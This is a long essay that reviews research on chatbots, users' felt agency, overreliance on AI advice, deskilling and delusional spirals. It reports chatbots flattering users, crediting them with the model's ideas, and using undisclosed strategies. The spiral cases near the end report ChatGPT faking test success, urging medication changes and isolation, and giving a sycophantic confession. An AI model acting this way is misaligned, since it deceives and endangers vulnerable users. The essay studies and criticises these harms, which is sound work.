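Neither process depends on where an intention came from. If a loop has changed what someone wants, they can still feel fully in control when they get it. The feeling might grow as the loop continues, because a system that adapts to its user should surprise them less often. This is a prediction from the theories, and testing it would take an experiment lasting weeks.

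### Felt control when a computer helps

In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) tested how hidden help affects people's sense of control. Seventeen students used the left and right keys to steer a moving dot into a square. The dot responded after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the 60 trials, once the dot was heading roughly the right way, the program ignored any key press that would have turned it away from the square. After each trial, students rated how much control they had over the dot on a nine-point scale.

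In the assisted trials, the program ignored 31.5% of key presses at the shortest delay and 50.4% at the longest. Students still rated their control higher overall with this help, which raised their ratings at the two longer delays and made no difference at the shortest. Only one student noticed that the program was ignoring many commands as the dot headed for the square. The help seemed to raise ratings because students reached the square sooner and took this as a sign that they were in control.

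They weren't entirely wrong, since they wanted the dot in the square and the help got it there faster. They had less control over the dot's direction but arguably more over the outcome. Their ratings also fell sharply as the delay grew, so felt control reflected some real changes, but not the loss of a third to a half of their commands.

People may still overestimate their control when they know they are being helped. According to the review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, people's judgements of their own agency follow their performance even when they know that outside factors largely explain that performance. In *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (Davis, Abbott and Stuart, 2025), 20 people used a shoulder harness to close a virtual gripper around a falling object, with robotic help that began at different moments. Participants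 felt more agency when the help began closer to their own reaction times, even if they knew they were being helped.

Other experiments have found that help reduces people's sense of control. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes one by Coyle and colleagues, in which a computer helped people steer a mouse towards a target. The researchers measured the sense of control indirectly through intentional binding, the tendency to judge the time between a voluntary act and its effect as shorter than it was. Mild help left this tendency in place, but medium and high levels significantly reduced it. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people felt less agency and control when they replied to emails by answering an AI system's questions than when they wrote without AI or used ordinary prompts.

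These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because a rating and an indirect measure can disagree. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, used both measures in a game with 50 participants. Participants pressed a key, the computer announced "left" or "right", and a character moved that way to win or lose points. Intentional binding, the indirect measure, occurred for the announcement but not for the character's move. Yet when asked, participants said they had caused the move if they had chosen its direction, and mostly said they had not if the computer had picked it at random.

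Those answers were sensible, and they suggest that people can work out their part in a result without a feeling to guide them. A chatbot makes this harder because a user's prompt may specify the topic but leave most of the content to the model. Users therefore can't reliably judge how much of the result is their own from the fact that they gave an instruction.

### Users who feel more capable

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. The study was for Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Between April and July 2025, participants kept video diaries and gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. Most linked their use of AI to greater personal agency, a broad sense that they could do more with their lives.

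The researchers sorted these gains into five kinds: completing tasks, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with other people and navigating institutions. One participant identified a broken door part from a photograph and fixed the door. A parent in Singapore learned enough about autism services to judge clinicians' expertise. Participants reported fewer gains with institutions than in the other areas, and they generally did not feel more able to influence the labour market, government or AI itself.

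These perceived gains kept people using chatbots even after serious errors. A business owner, called Rhonda in the study, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%. If perceived gains drive use in this way, they could sustain a loop in which using a chatbot makes people feel capable, and that feeling leads them to use it more. People in such a loop might treat an error as a minor setback when it could have served as a warning.

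The evidence for that loop is people's own explanation of why they kept going. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causes and that some gains may be illusory. They also recruited only daily users, so the study excluded anyone who had tried a chatbot, felt no more capable and stopped using it.

Participants were aware of the risks. One who used AI for data analysis worried that he was "getting dumb" after he caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum. Others felt no gain, including a man who already had a strong sense of control over his life. People whose lives were unpredictable perceived the largest gains. One had recently lost a parent and grown apart from friends and family, and the chatbot had replaced the support she used to get from her best friend. People in her position may benefit most from a chatbot, but they may also have the fewest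 people to tell them if it is misleading them.

### Conversations that users liked

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, examined what happened in them rather than how capable people felt. It treats people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. By this definition, someone can act effectively and still be disempowered, so Rhonda's sense of being more capable would not rule out disempowerment.

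A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used Claude models to screen conversations from one week in December 2025 and rate the relevant ones from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, a case is mild if the AI fails to correct a minor error, moderate if it validates a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion or invents information. On a test set, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's.

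Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Distorted beliefs were most often about what somebody else was thinking, which is what the man keeps asking about.

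The researchers also found signs that people had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions that conflicted with their values in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably too low, because someone who later regrets following advice may never return to the chat to say so.

To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or down.

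| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgement or acted against their own values | Well below average |

Users who gave low ratings often expressed regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted a distorted belief still held it, even though some had ended relationships or lost money because of it. The researchers take these users' high ratings as a sign that people's beliefs can be distorted without their noticing.

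That interpretation is plausible, but much of the contrast could come from how the researchers identified these cases. They identified adopted beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which a grateful user would make, and regretted actions partly by the regret itself. The ratings also came from different people, so they don't show anyone changing their mind. And a user who said "it wasn't me" may have been disowning a message because it went badly. The same user might have felt that the message was entirely their own if the partner had replied warmly.

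Still, this kind of regret depends on a visible bad result. When a message is ignored or gets an angry reply, the sender can compare that result with what they intended. The man's belief about his colleague may never produce such a clear mismatch.

High ratings could also feed back into training. The researchers tested this with a preference model on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. The test covered only this preference model, and the ratings are still a reason for concern about training on approval.

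### Whose idea it was

A person may feel in control of a conversation because they wrongly think its ideas were theirs. Tuor (2026), in *Dead Cognitions*, argues that chatbots encourage this mistake through "attribution laundering", in which a model does most of the thinking and then credits the user with the result. For example, when a user types a muddled question, the model could reply that the user may be confusing two issues and offer to separate them, or it could reply that the user is touching on an important tension and offer to draw out what they mean. Tuor expects raters to prefer the second reply almost every time, so training would favour it. Users would then become steadily worse at judging their own contribution.

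Tuor's essay offers this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment, but it does contain one small case. Tuor wrote the essay with Claude, which is listed as co-author, and asked the model to colour the text by who had contributed each idea. Claude credited Tuor with spotting a gap in the research that Claude had identified, and failed to credit him with the idea of colour-coding. He caught both mistakes. The case shows that a model can give a user too much credit, and that a user who is looking for the error can notice it, at least on the same day.

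Memory is much less reliable after a week. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people produce 40 short ideas for practical problems and write a sentence about each. For half of the ideas and half of the sentences, they used a chatbot and pasted in its text. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said whether they had produced each idea and each sentence alone or with AI. The table shows how well they remembered where the ideas came from.

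| Source of idea | Source of sentence | Correct about the idea | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 85.2 |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 80.0 |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 78.9 |

When people had put the AI's idea into their own words, they claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time, a higher error rate than random guessing would give. They were almost as confident about these cases as about unaided work, and no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

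People sometimes take credit for what AI does, but they also credit AI with their own ideas. When the idea was theirs but AI wrote the sentence, they credited the idea to AI 36% of the time. Many said they had used the writing style as a clue, which would explain both errors, since style is weak evidence of who had the idea.

The researchers did not instruct the chatbot to praise users or credit them with its ideas, so the experiment did not test attribution laundering. It shows that people can lose track of an idea's source without flattery. To test Tuor's claim, researchers could give two groups the same AI-generated ideas, credit the user in only one group, and later ask both groups whose ideas they were.

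Forgetting where an idea came from matters in a loop because people may discount an idea they know came from a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot suggests that the man's manager may be involved too, and he explains this to a friend in his own words. A week later, he may remember it as something he worked out himself. If he then mentions the idea to the chatbot and the chatbot agrees, he will seem to have two sources for it, his own reasoning and the chatbot, even though it came only from the chatbot.

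### Seeing the chatbot as someone

The agency discussed so far is the user's own. People also attribute agency to chatbots, which could affect whether they notice being influenced. Someone who sees the chatbot as a being with aims has a reason to ask what it wants from them, but they may also trust it as they would a friend.

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with Day, an AI companion that followed conversational strategies the researchers had not disclosed. When Day kept pressing for more about a participant's feelings, it seemed more intentional, and some participants felt "pushed". When it said it was bored and changed the subject, they saw it as deliberately taking over. At the end, the researchers revealed Day's strategies and the profiles it had built of participants, which left some feeling empowered and others disenchanted.

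These reactions suggest that people notice an influence more easily when it resists them. A chatbot that agrees with the man and follows his lead offers no such resistance, however much it seems like a person. Yun and colleagues did not compare felt influence with measured influence, so it is unclear whether the participants who felt pushed were the ones Day influenced most.

Some evidence links seeing a chatbot as an authority or a loved one with greater harm. *Who's in Charge?* found that the potential for disempowerment was more likely to have been realised when users deferred to Claude as an authority or were strongly attached to it. The causation may run the other way, since a person who has already adopted a chatbot's view of the world has more reason to treat it as an authority. Cheng and colleagues also found that telling people that advice came from a human instead of an AI system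 did not significantly change its effect on them.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving people identical advice from either a chatbot with a name and personality or a plain tool, then comparing how far their views moved with how far they thought they had moved. Until someone runs it, the best guess is that seeing a chatbot as a person helps people notice when it openly pressures them, but does little to help them notice when it influences them by agreeing with them.

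### Telling a real gain from a felt one

Many perceived gains are probably real. The participant's door works again, and another participant says she has earned more since AI began helping her write emails and prepare for meetings. A gain can be real even if it depends on a tool. *Who's in Charge?* does not count people as disempowered, for example, if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. On this view, daily users are right to feel more capable, and most feel no push because any push is weak.

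Asking people how capable they feel cannot show whether they are in control, because they would feel capable either way. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) makes a similar point about creative work, where people's sense of agency does not reliably match what they contributed.

A better study would ask participants, before they had access to the chatbot, to write down what they wanted to achieve in the next six months and what would count as success. Researchers would then give a random half of them access, and judges who did not know who had access would assess the results. If the people with access achieved more of their recorded goals, they would have gained something real. Testing both groups without AI at the end would show how much of the gain depended on continued access.

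The study would also need to track participants' goals, because a loop can change what people want. Someone could abandon every goal on their list, achieve a new set and feel more capable. Participants could write a second list at the end, and researchers could check whether the goals of people with access had changed more than those of people without it. A larger change would be evidence of influence but not necessarily of harm, since people can have good reasons to change their goals, such as learning what is possible.

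With those measurements, researchers could compare how much each person with access felt they had gained with how much they had achieved. The feeling would be a useful guide if the two rose together, but not if people who had achieved none of their goals, old or new, felt just as empowered as those who had achieved most of them.

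## Dependence on advice and the loss of an independent check

People who cannot rely on their memory, the replies or their feeling of control can still compare their view with something outside the loop. For the man who suspects his colleague, that could be a friend at work or the record of who received which invitation. For a doctor who uses AI, it is often the judgement she forms before she looks at the program's answer. These comparisons help only if people keep making them and remain able to make them, and dependence on advice could undermine both. Studying this dependence could also test the stronger claim that people lose an ability to notice.

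### Why people stop checking

Several terms for how people rely on advice from machines come from research on automation, much of it about pilots. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself, even when the advice is wrong. Complacency, which the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues studied, is a failure to monitor a trusted system, so that its errors go undetected. Calibrated trust, as John Lee and Katrina See use the term, is trust that matches the system's reliability. Someone with calibrated trust might rarely check a calculator but always check a chatbot's legal citations.

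Trust can drift out of line without anyone being careless. Suppose one in ten of a system's answers is wrong, and a user catches every error in the answers she checks:

errors she sees = error rate × share of answers she checks

The system is 90% reliable, so if she checks half of every 100 answers, she finds five errors. That seems too few to justify 50 checks, so she cuts back to one answer in ten and finds one error in every 100 answers. If she judges the system by how many errors she finds per 100 answers, its reliability appears to have improved from 95% to 99%, although it hasn't changed. Her trust grows because she checks less, which gives her a reason to check even less. She could avoid the mistake by dividing the errors she finds by the number of checks she makes, as long as she still checks some answers.

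Errors can also stay hidden from people who see only a few cases each. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not work out what share of cases it missed.

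Chatbots may also weaken the urge to check in other ways. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant, fluent answers reduce the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth suggests that a chatbot's caveats make it seem as if something is already checking for errors, so the person supervising it relaxes. This is plausible, but Hallsworth does not test it.

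### Following wrong advice

Wrong advice can mislead experts. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
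|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real screening systems, and no patient's care depended on the readings. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much that early success contributed to their trust.

A missing warning can mislead people too. In a smaller study in the same review, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

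People without specialist training also tend to follow bad advice. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. The 1,372 participants accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to accept the faulty reasoning.

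In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos with the help of a reliable assistant. In the last round, the researchers replaced it with a deceptive one without telling them. Accuracy fell to about 20% among people who had not watched the relevant part of the video.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn from experience which advisers to distrust. Participants adjusted their reliance when they found out the right answers. When they did not find out, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them as much as one that had always been right. The man is in the second position, since nobody tells him after each conversation what his colleague intended.

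Admitting ignorance is another safeguard, and access to advice can weaken it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who could consult an AI system almost stopped saying they didn't know, although the system was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, they felt more confident than people without AI and answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they would have got right alone.

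People can recognize some bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants using one version of the interface followed 67.8% of the AI's correct suggestions and 56.2% of its wrong ones. With a version that gave more information, they followed 77.4% and 64.6%. The extra information made participants agree with the AI more often but hardly improved their ability to tell good advice from bad.

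*Beyond Time Saved* (2026) cites a much lower estimate from a study of prescribing, in which clinicians abandoned a correct judgement in about 5% of cases after receiving wrong automated advice. Those clinicians had already reached their own judgement, which may have made the advice easier to resist.

All of these results could arise because people don't bother to check advice, even if they still can. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that the bonus and feedback together raised the rejection of faulty advice from 20% to 42%. At least some people could catch errors when they had a reason to try, although the feedback also showed them that the assistant made mistakes.

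### Skill without the system

In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) distinguish automation bias and complacency from a loss of skill. Taking the system away would end the bias and complacency but would not restore the skill.

The paper also explains why people might not notice the loss. A surgeon who stops operating knows that she is out of practice, but one who operates with AI help has little reason to suspect that her own judgement is getting less exercise, because she is still operating and her patients do well. The paper is theoretical and reports no data on AI. Its closest evidence comes from a study by Casner and colleagues of pilots who had learned to fly by hand but had spent most of their careers using automation. Their handling of the controls was rusty but largely intact.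 They did much worse at keeping track of the plane's position and at recognising failed instruments, which is one way of noticing that something is wrong.

The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Sánchez reports that they compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with examinations also done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result was a surprise and that overreliance was probably part of the cause.

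The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so other differences between the patients, or between the seasons, could explain some of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such decline in Norway (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

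| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did their unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians had also gained nothing from the system, so they may never have depended on it. And the Norwegian figures would not show a decline in finding polyps smaller than 5 millimetres.

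A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline, and a commentary on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring. However, doctors gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. The detection rates also do not show what the doctors believed about their own skill, so the idea that doctors fail to notice such a loss is still a hypothesis.

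### Overrating one's work and speed

People who use AI may also misjudge how well they are doing with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT to answer 20 reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. On average, they got 12.98 right but thought they had got 16.50. They had expected 15.96 before they began, so working through the problems did not correct their optimism. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately.

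Participants also overestimated how much AI helped them. They guessed they would have scored 11.61 alone, which implies they thought AI had added 4.9 points. An earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI averaged 9.45, which suggests the actual gain was about 3.5 points.

That earlier sample was not a control group. The final version of the research, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, covered two experiments with about 500 people, half of whom worked without AI, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a summary from the Finnish research institute HIIT. The researchers promised participants extra pay for accurate self-assessment. Most AI users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, so they had little basis for judging its answers.

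AI use does not always inflate self-assessment. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test, and on average they underestimated them whether or not they had worked with AI. Those without AI guessed 0.93 points too low and those with an ordinary AI assistant 0.53 points too low, and the differences among all the groups were not significant. Participants in the ChatGPT study instead rated answers they had just produced with AI, and AI use may inflate only that kind of judgement.

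METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared programmers' beliefs about how much AI sped them up with its measured effect (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and at the end they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

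The slowdown no longer holds. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, calculates that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers by the second quarter of 2026. The result still matters here because experienced people, after weeks of work, were wrong about whether a tool had helped or hindered them.

In a new experiment that METR (2026) began in August 2025, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among ten programmers from the first study and 4% less among 47 new ones, though neither estimate ruled out a slowdown. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks for that reason, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably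 also discouraged some people from taking part.

The programmers may have been right to refuse to work without AI if it was saving them hours. But their refusal removed the unaided baseline needed to measure how many hours it saved, mainly for those who expected the most from AI. People can lose an outside reference this way even if their skills don't get worse.

The programmers' predictions did carry some information. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks where programmers had predicted a large gain, compared with 6% overall. People may be able to tell which tasks AI helps them with more, without knowing how much it helps.

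METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The typical respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have discounted how productive they felt because they knew about the earlier experiment. If so, an outside measurement can correct people's impressions. But they may also have overcorrected, or their work may have suited AI less.

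### Handing over a belief

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, apply the idea of dependence to beliefs. They say that a person has offloaded a belief onto an AI system if three conditions hold:

1. The system's output helped to cause the belief.
2. The person reasons or acts on it.
3. It goes on guiding them in line with what the system originally said.

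This differs from delegation, in which someone asks a system to collect the arguments but makes the decision themselves. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help with wording a complaint to their partner, and the chatbot adds that the partner was inconsiderate. Getting help with the wording is ordinary delegation. But if the user then starts an argument because they believe their partner does not respect them, and bases later decisions on that belief, they have also handed over their judgment of their partner.

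The definition of offloading also covers keeping a belief because the system continues to affirm it, so it could apply to the man even though he had his suspicion before he opened the chatbot. Guingrich and colleagues add that a person can meet the first condition and still feel that the belief is entirely their own.

One offloaded belief can also lead to others, as when someone accepts a chatbot's view of which news sources are reliable and then believes whatever those sources report. If the chatbot suggests that the man's friend is too trusting to see what is going on, and he accepts this, he will discount her next remark in the colleague's defence. He can still ask her for an independent opinion, but it no longer works as a check.

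The paper is conceptual and includes no experiment, so it cannot show how often any of this happens. The first condition is also hard to verify because it depends on what the person would have believed without the system.

### A decline or a constant blind spot

Showing that an ability declines requires longitudinal evidence, which follows people over time. Most of the experiments on wrong advice are cross-sectional, meaning that they compare people or conditions at one point. They show that people often miss errors, but those people may have been equally bad at catching them on the first day they used AI. Even the experiments that ran over repeated conversations with a consistently wrong assistant showed that people failed to learn, not that they became worse at noticing errors.

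The longitudinal evidence is mostly about skill and effort. The colonoscopy studies disagree, and the month-long study of fake news by Rani and colleagues found lower unaided accuracy at the end by one measure but not by another. FutureEd reports that among students using an online maths program, time spent on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by 31% in high school and 27% in college between early 2023 and late 2025. Time spent on graphing problems, which are harder to give to one, stayed about the same. This suggests that students were getting less practice, but it does not measure what they could still do.

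None of these studies tested how well the same people noticed bad advice, or their own drift, before and after a long period of use. For now, they better support the view that people consistently miss these problems than the view that they miss more of them over time. The difference matters in practice because people who have lost the skill of checking need to relearn it, whereas a reason to start again may be enough for those who have merely stopped.

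### When it makes sense to rely on a better judge

One objection is that people should rely on a system that judges better than they do. Autopilots, for example, have made flying safer. Overruling good advice can also make people less accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every suggestion. They overruled 30.5% of the suggestions, most of them correct, and were right about 64% of the time. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors scored 74% on difficult cases without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

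The objection is strongest where someone has measured the results of relying on the system. In a Swedish trial of over 100,000 women, also covered in Sánchez's review, AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading work by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support. A radiologist in that programme has good reason to rely on the system, even if she could not have learned this from her own cases.

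Macnamara and colleagues cite research suggesting that, under heavy workloads, automation does more harm than good when its accuracy falls below about 70%, and that some people keep relying on it even then. They accept that losing a skill may not matter where a system is nearly perfect in nearly all circumstances. It matters more where new problems keep appearing or the system can fail.

A less accurate person can still be useful if their errors differ from the system's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. That benefit shrinks if people see the advice first and move towards it, because the system's errors then appear in both judgements.

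Even reasonable reliance can leave a person unable to notice a change. The participants in the video study had good reason to trust their assistant until the researchers replaced it. Someone who sensibly stops checking a system that is right 95% of the time will not find out that an update has lowered its accuracy to 80%, unless someone else is still measuring it.

The man can't use these grounds to defend his reliance on his chatbot, because nobody has measured how accurately it judges colleagues' motives from a user's description alone. When he defers to it, he is also partly deferring to his own suspicion, which shapes the description he gives it.

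## What severe cases show about noticing and getting out

The man who suspects his colleague may never learn whether he was wrong. In a delusional spiral, someone grows more confident in a false belief over a long exchange with a chatbot. Sometimes the belief is so extreme that it collapses, and the transcript can then show when the person first had doubts and what happened to those doubts. In two of the best-documented cases, Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres became suspicious and took their suspicions to the chatbot.

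### Allan Brooks

In May 2025, Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter who lived near Toronto, watched a video about pi with his son and then asked ChatGPT about it. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how the chatbot praised his casual remarks. Within 36 messages, it told him he was saying what advanced thinkers were only beginning to whisper. Brooks came to believe that he and the chatbot, which he named Lawrence, had invented a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. He spent 300 hours on the conversation in three weeks, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

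He had doubts from the first night, when he asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional. It said he was "not even remotely crazy". He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all. A week in, he came close to describing the loop when he asked whether the chatbot was stuck in a role-play that existed only within their conversation, but it assured him that the work was real.

Brooks also looked for evidence outside the conversation.

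| Check | Result | Why it did not end the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Four friends | Curious and enthusiastic | They were going by screenshots of ChatGPT's replies |
| Computer tests of the theory | Success, according to ChatGPT | ChatGPT ran the tests and faked success when they made little headway |
| Security experts and agencies | One reply, then silence | ChatGPT said people were silent because the findings were so serious |
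| Google's chatbot Gemini, asked a leading question | If the theory worked, he would be a modern Einstein | The answer assumed what he needed to check |
| His older brother | Told him to snap out of it | Brooks played down his beliefs to him, and ChatGPT explained why his brother was wrong |

Brooks's brother was right, but by then Brooks trusted ChatGPT more. Most of the other checks depended on ChatGPT's account of the theory, so they weren't independent of the loop.

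At ChatGPT's suggestion, he had told dozens of researchers that he had decoded a message from aliens. None of them replied, and this further silence finally led him to open a new chat with Gemini on 24 May. He realised that his earlier questions had been leading, so this time he described the discovery as a hypothetical case and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero. For half an hour he passed each chatbot's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT wrote that it had made everything up.

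Another AI system, Gemini, ended the episode. Brooks consulted it because people had not replied to him. DT Next attributes Gemini's success to seeing the whole story at once rather than message by message. The reporters tested this by giving Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from the conversation and asking each for the next reply. Both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had, no matter where in the conversation they started. Switching to a different company's model was therefore not enough, and Brooks's first attempt with Gemini suggests that starting a separate chat was not enough either. His neutral question probably also mattered, though by then he was readier to hear the answer.

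Gemini could judge the claim from general knowledge of mathematics and computing, which would not settle the man's suspicion about his colleague.

The case gives little support to the stronger claim that a loop takes away a person's ability to notice it. In the second week, Brooks was still telling ChatGPT that he must have lost his mind. The clearer change was that he started hiding his beliefs from the brother who could have corrected them.

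### Eugene Torres

The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025) describes Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan who used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before he asked it about the idea that reality is a computer simulation. He had recently been through a difficult breakup. Within about a week, he believed he was trapped in a false universe and could escape by detaching his mind from it. He spent up to 16 hours a day with the chatbot. On its advice, he changed his medication, took more ketamine and cut ties with friends and family.

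About five days in, he told ChatGPT that a message advising him to get mental help had appeared and then vanished. The message may have come from a safety feature. ChatGPT blamed the forces he was trying to escape, which made the warning part of the story.

Torres became suspicious when he needed $20 to renew his subscription and the chatbot's ideas for raising it, including a script to recite to a co-worker, all failed. He told it to stop flattering him and tell the truth. ChatGPT replied that it had lied to him and manipulated him, that it had done the same to 12 other people, and that it was now reforming itself. Torres believed this too, and exposing the deception became his new mission. The chatbot suggested that he contact journalists.

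An event had made him suspicious, but the episode had not ended when the article appeared in June 2025. He was still using ChatGPT, and he thought that it was sentient and that he had to stop OpenAI from removing its morality.

Challenging a chatbot is informative only if a sycophantic chatbot would answer differently from an honest one. Torres's accusation that the chatbot was lying didn't meet that condition, because a sycophantic chatbot can agree with an accusation as readily as with a theory. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, told The New York Times that ChatGPT was still being sycophantic when it confessed. It gave Torres the admission he wanted, just as it had given Brooks the reassurance he wanted. Even so, the confession could easily have felt to Torres like a successful check.

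The same caution applies to ChatGPT's apology to Brooks. It came only after he had shown it Gemini's arguments, so it does not show that ChatGPT could have found the error without them.

### Other ways out

Some people stop when their life falls apart. Futurism's *Life Unraveled* describes Adam Thomas, who lost his job, emptied his savings and lived in a van in the desert over four months of talking to chatbots. He came out of it when he woke up penniless on a stranger's futon. A hospital stay does not always end an episode. According to Futurism's *Reality Break*, a man named Jacquez kept using ChatGPT after his, and his mental health continued to worsen. His family had questioned his supposed findings, but the chatbot's approval outweighed their doubts and drove them apart.

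For *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through a spiral and found the same rejection of concerns from other people, including family. One participant had tried to analyse the spiral with the chatbot's help. Afterwards, one participant took up activities unrelated to technology, while another would not give up chatbots because they were too useful for work.

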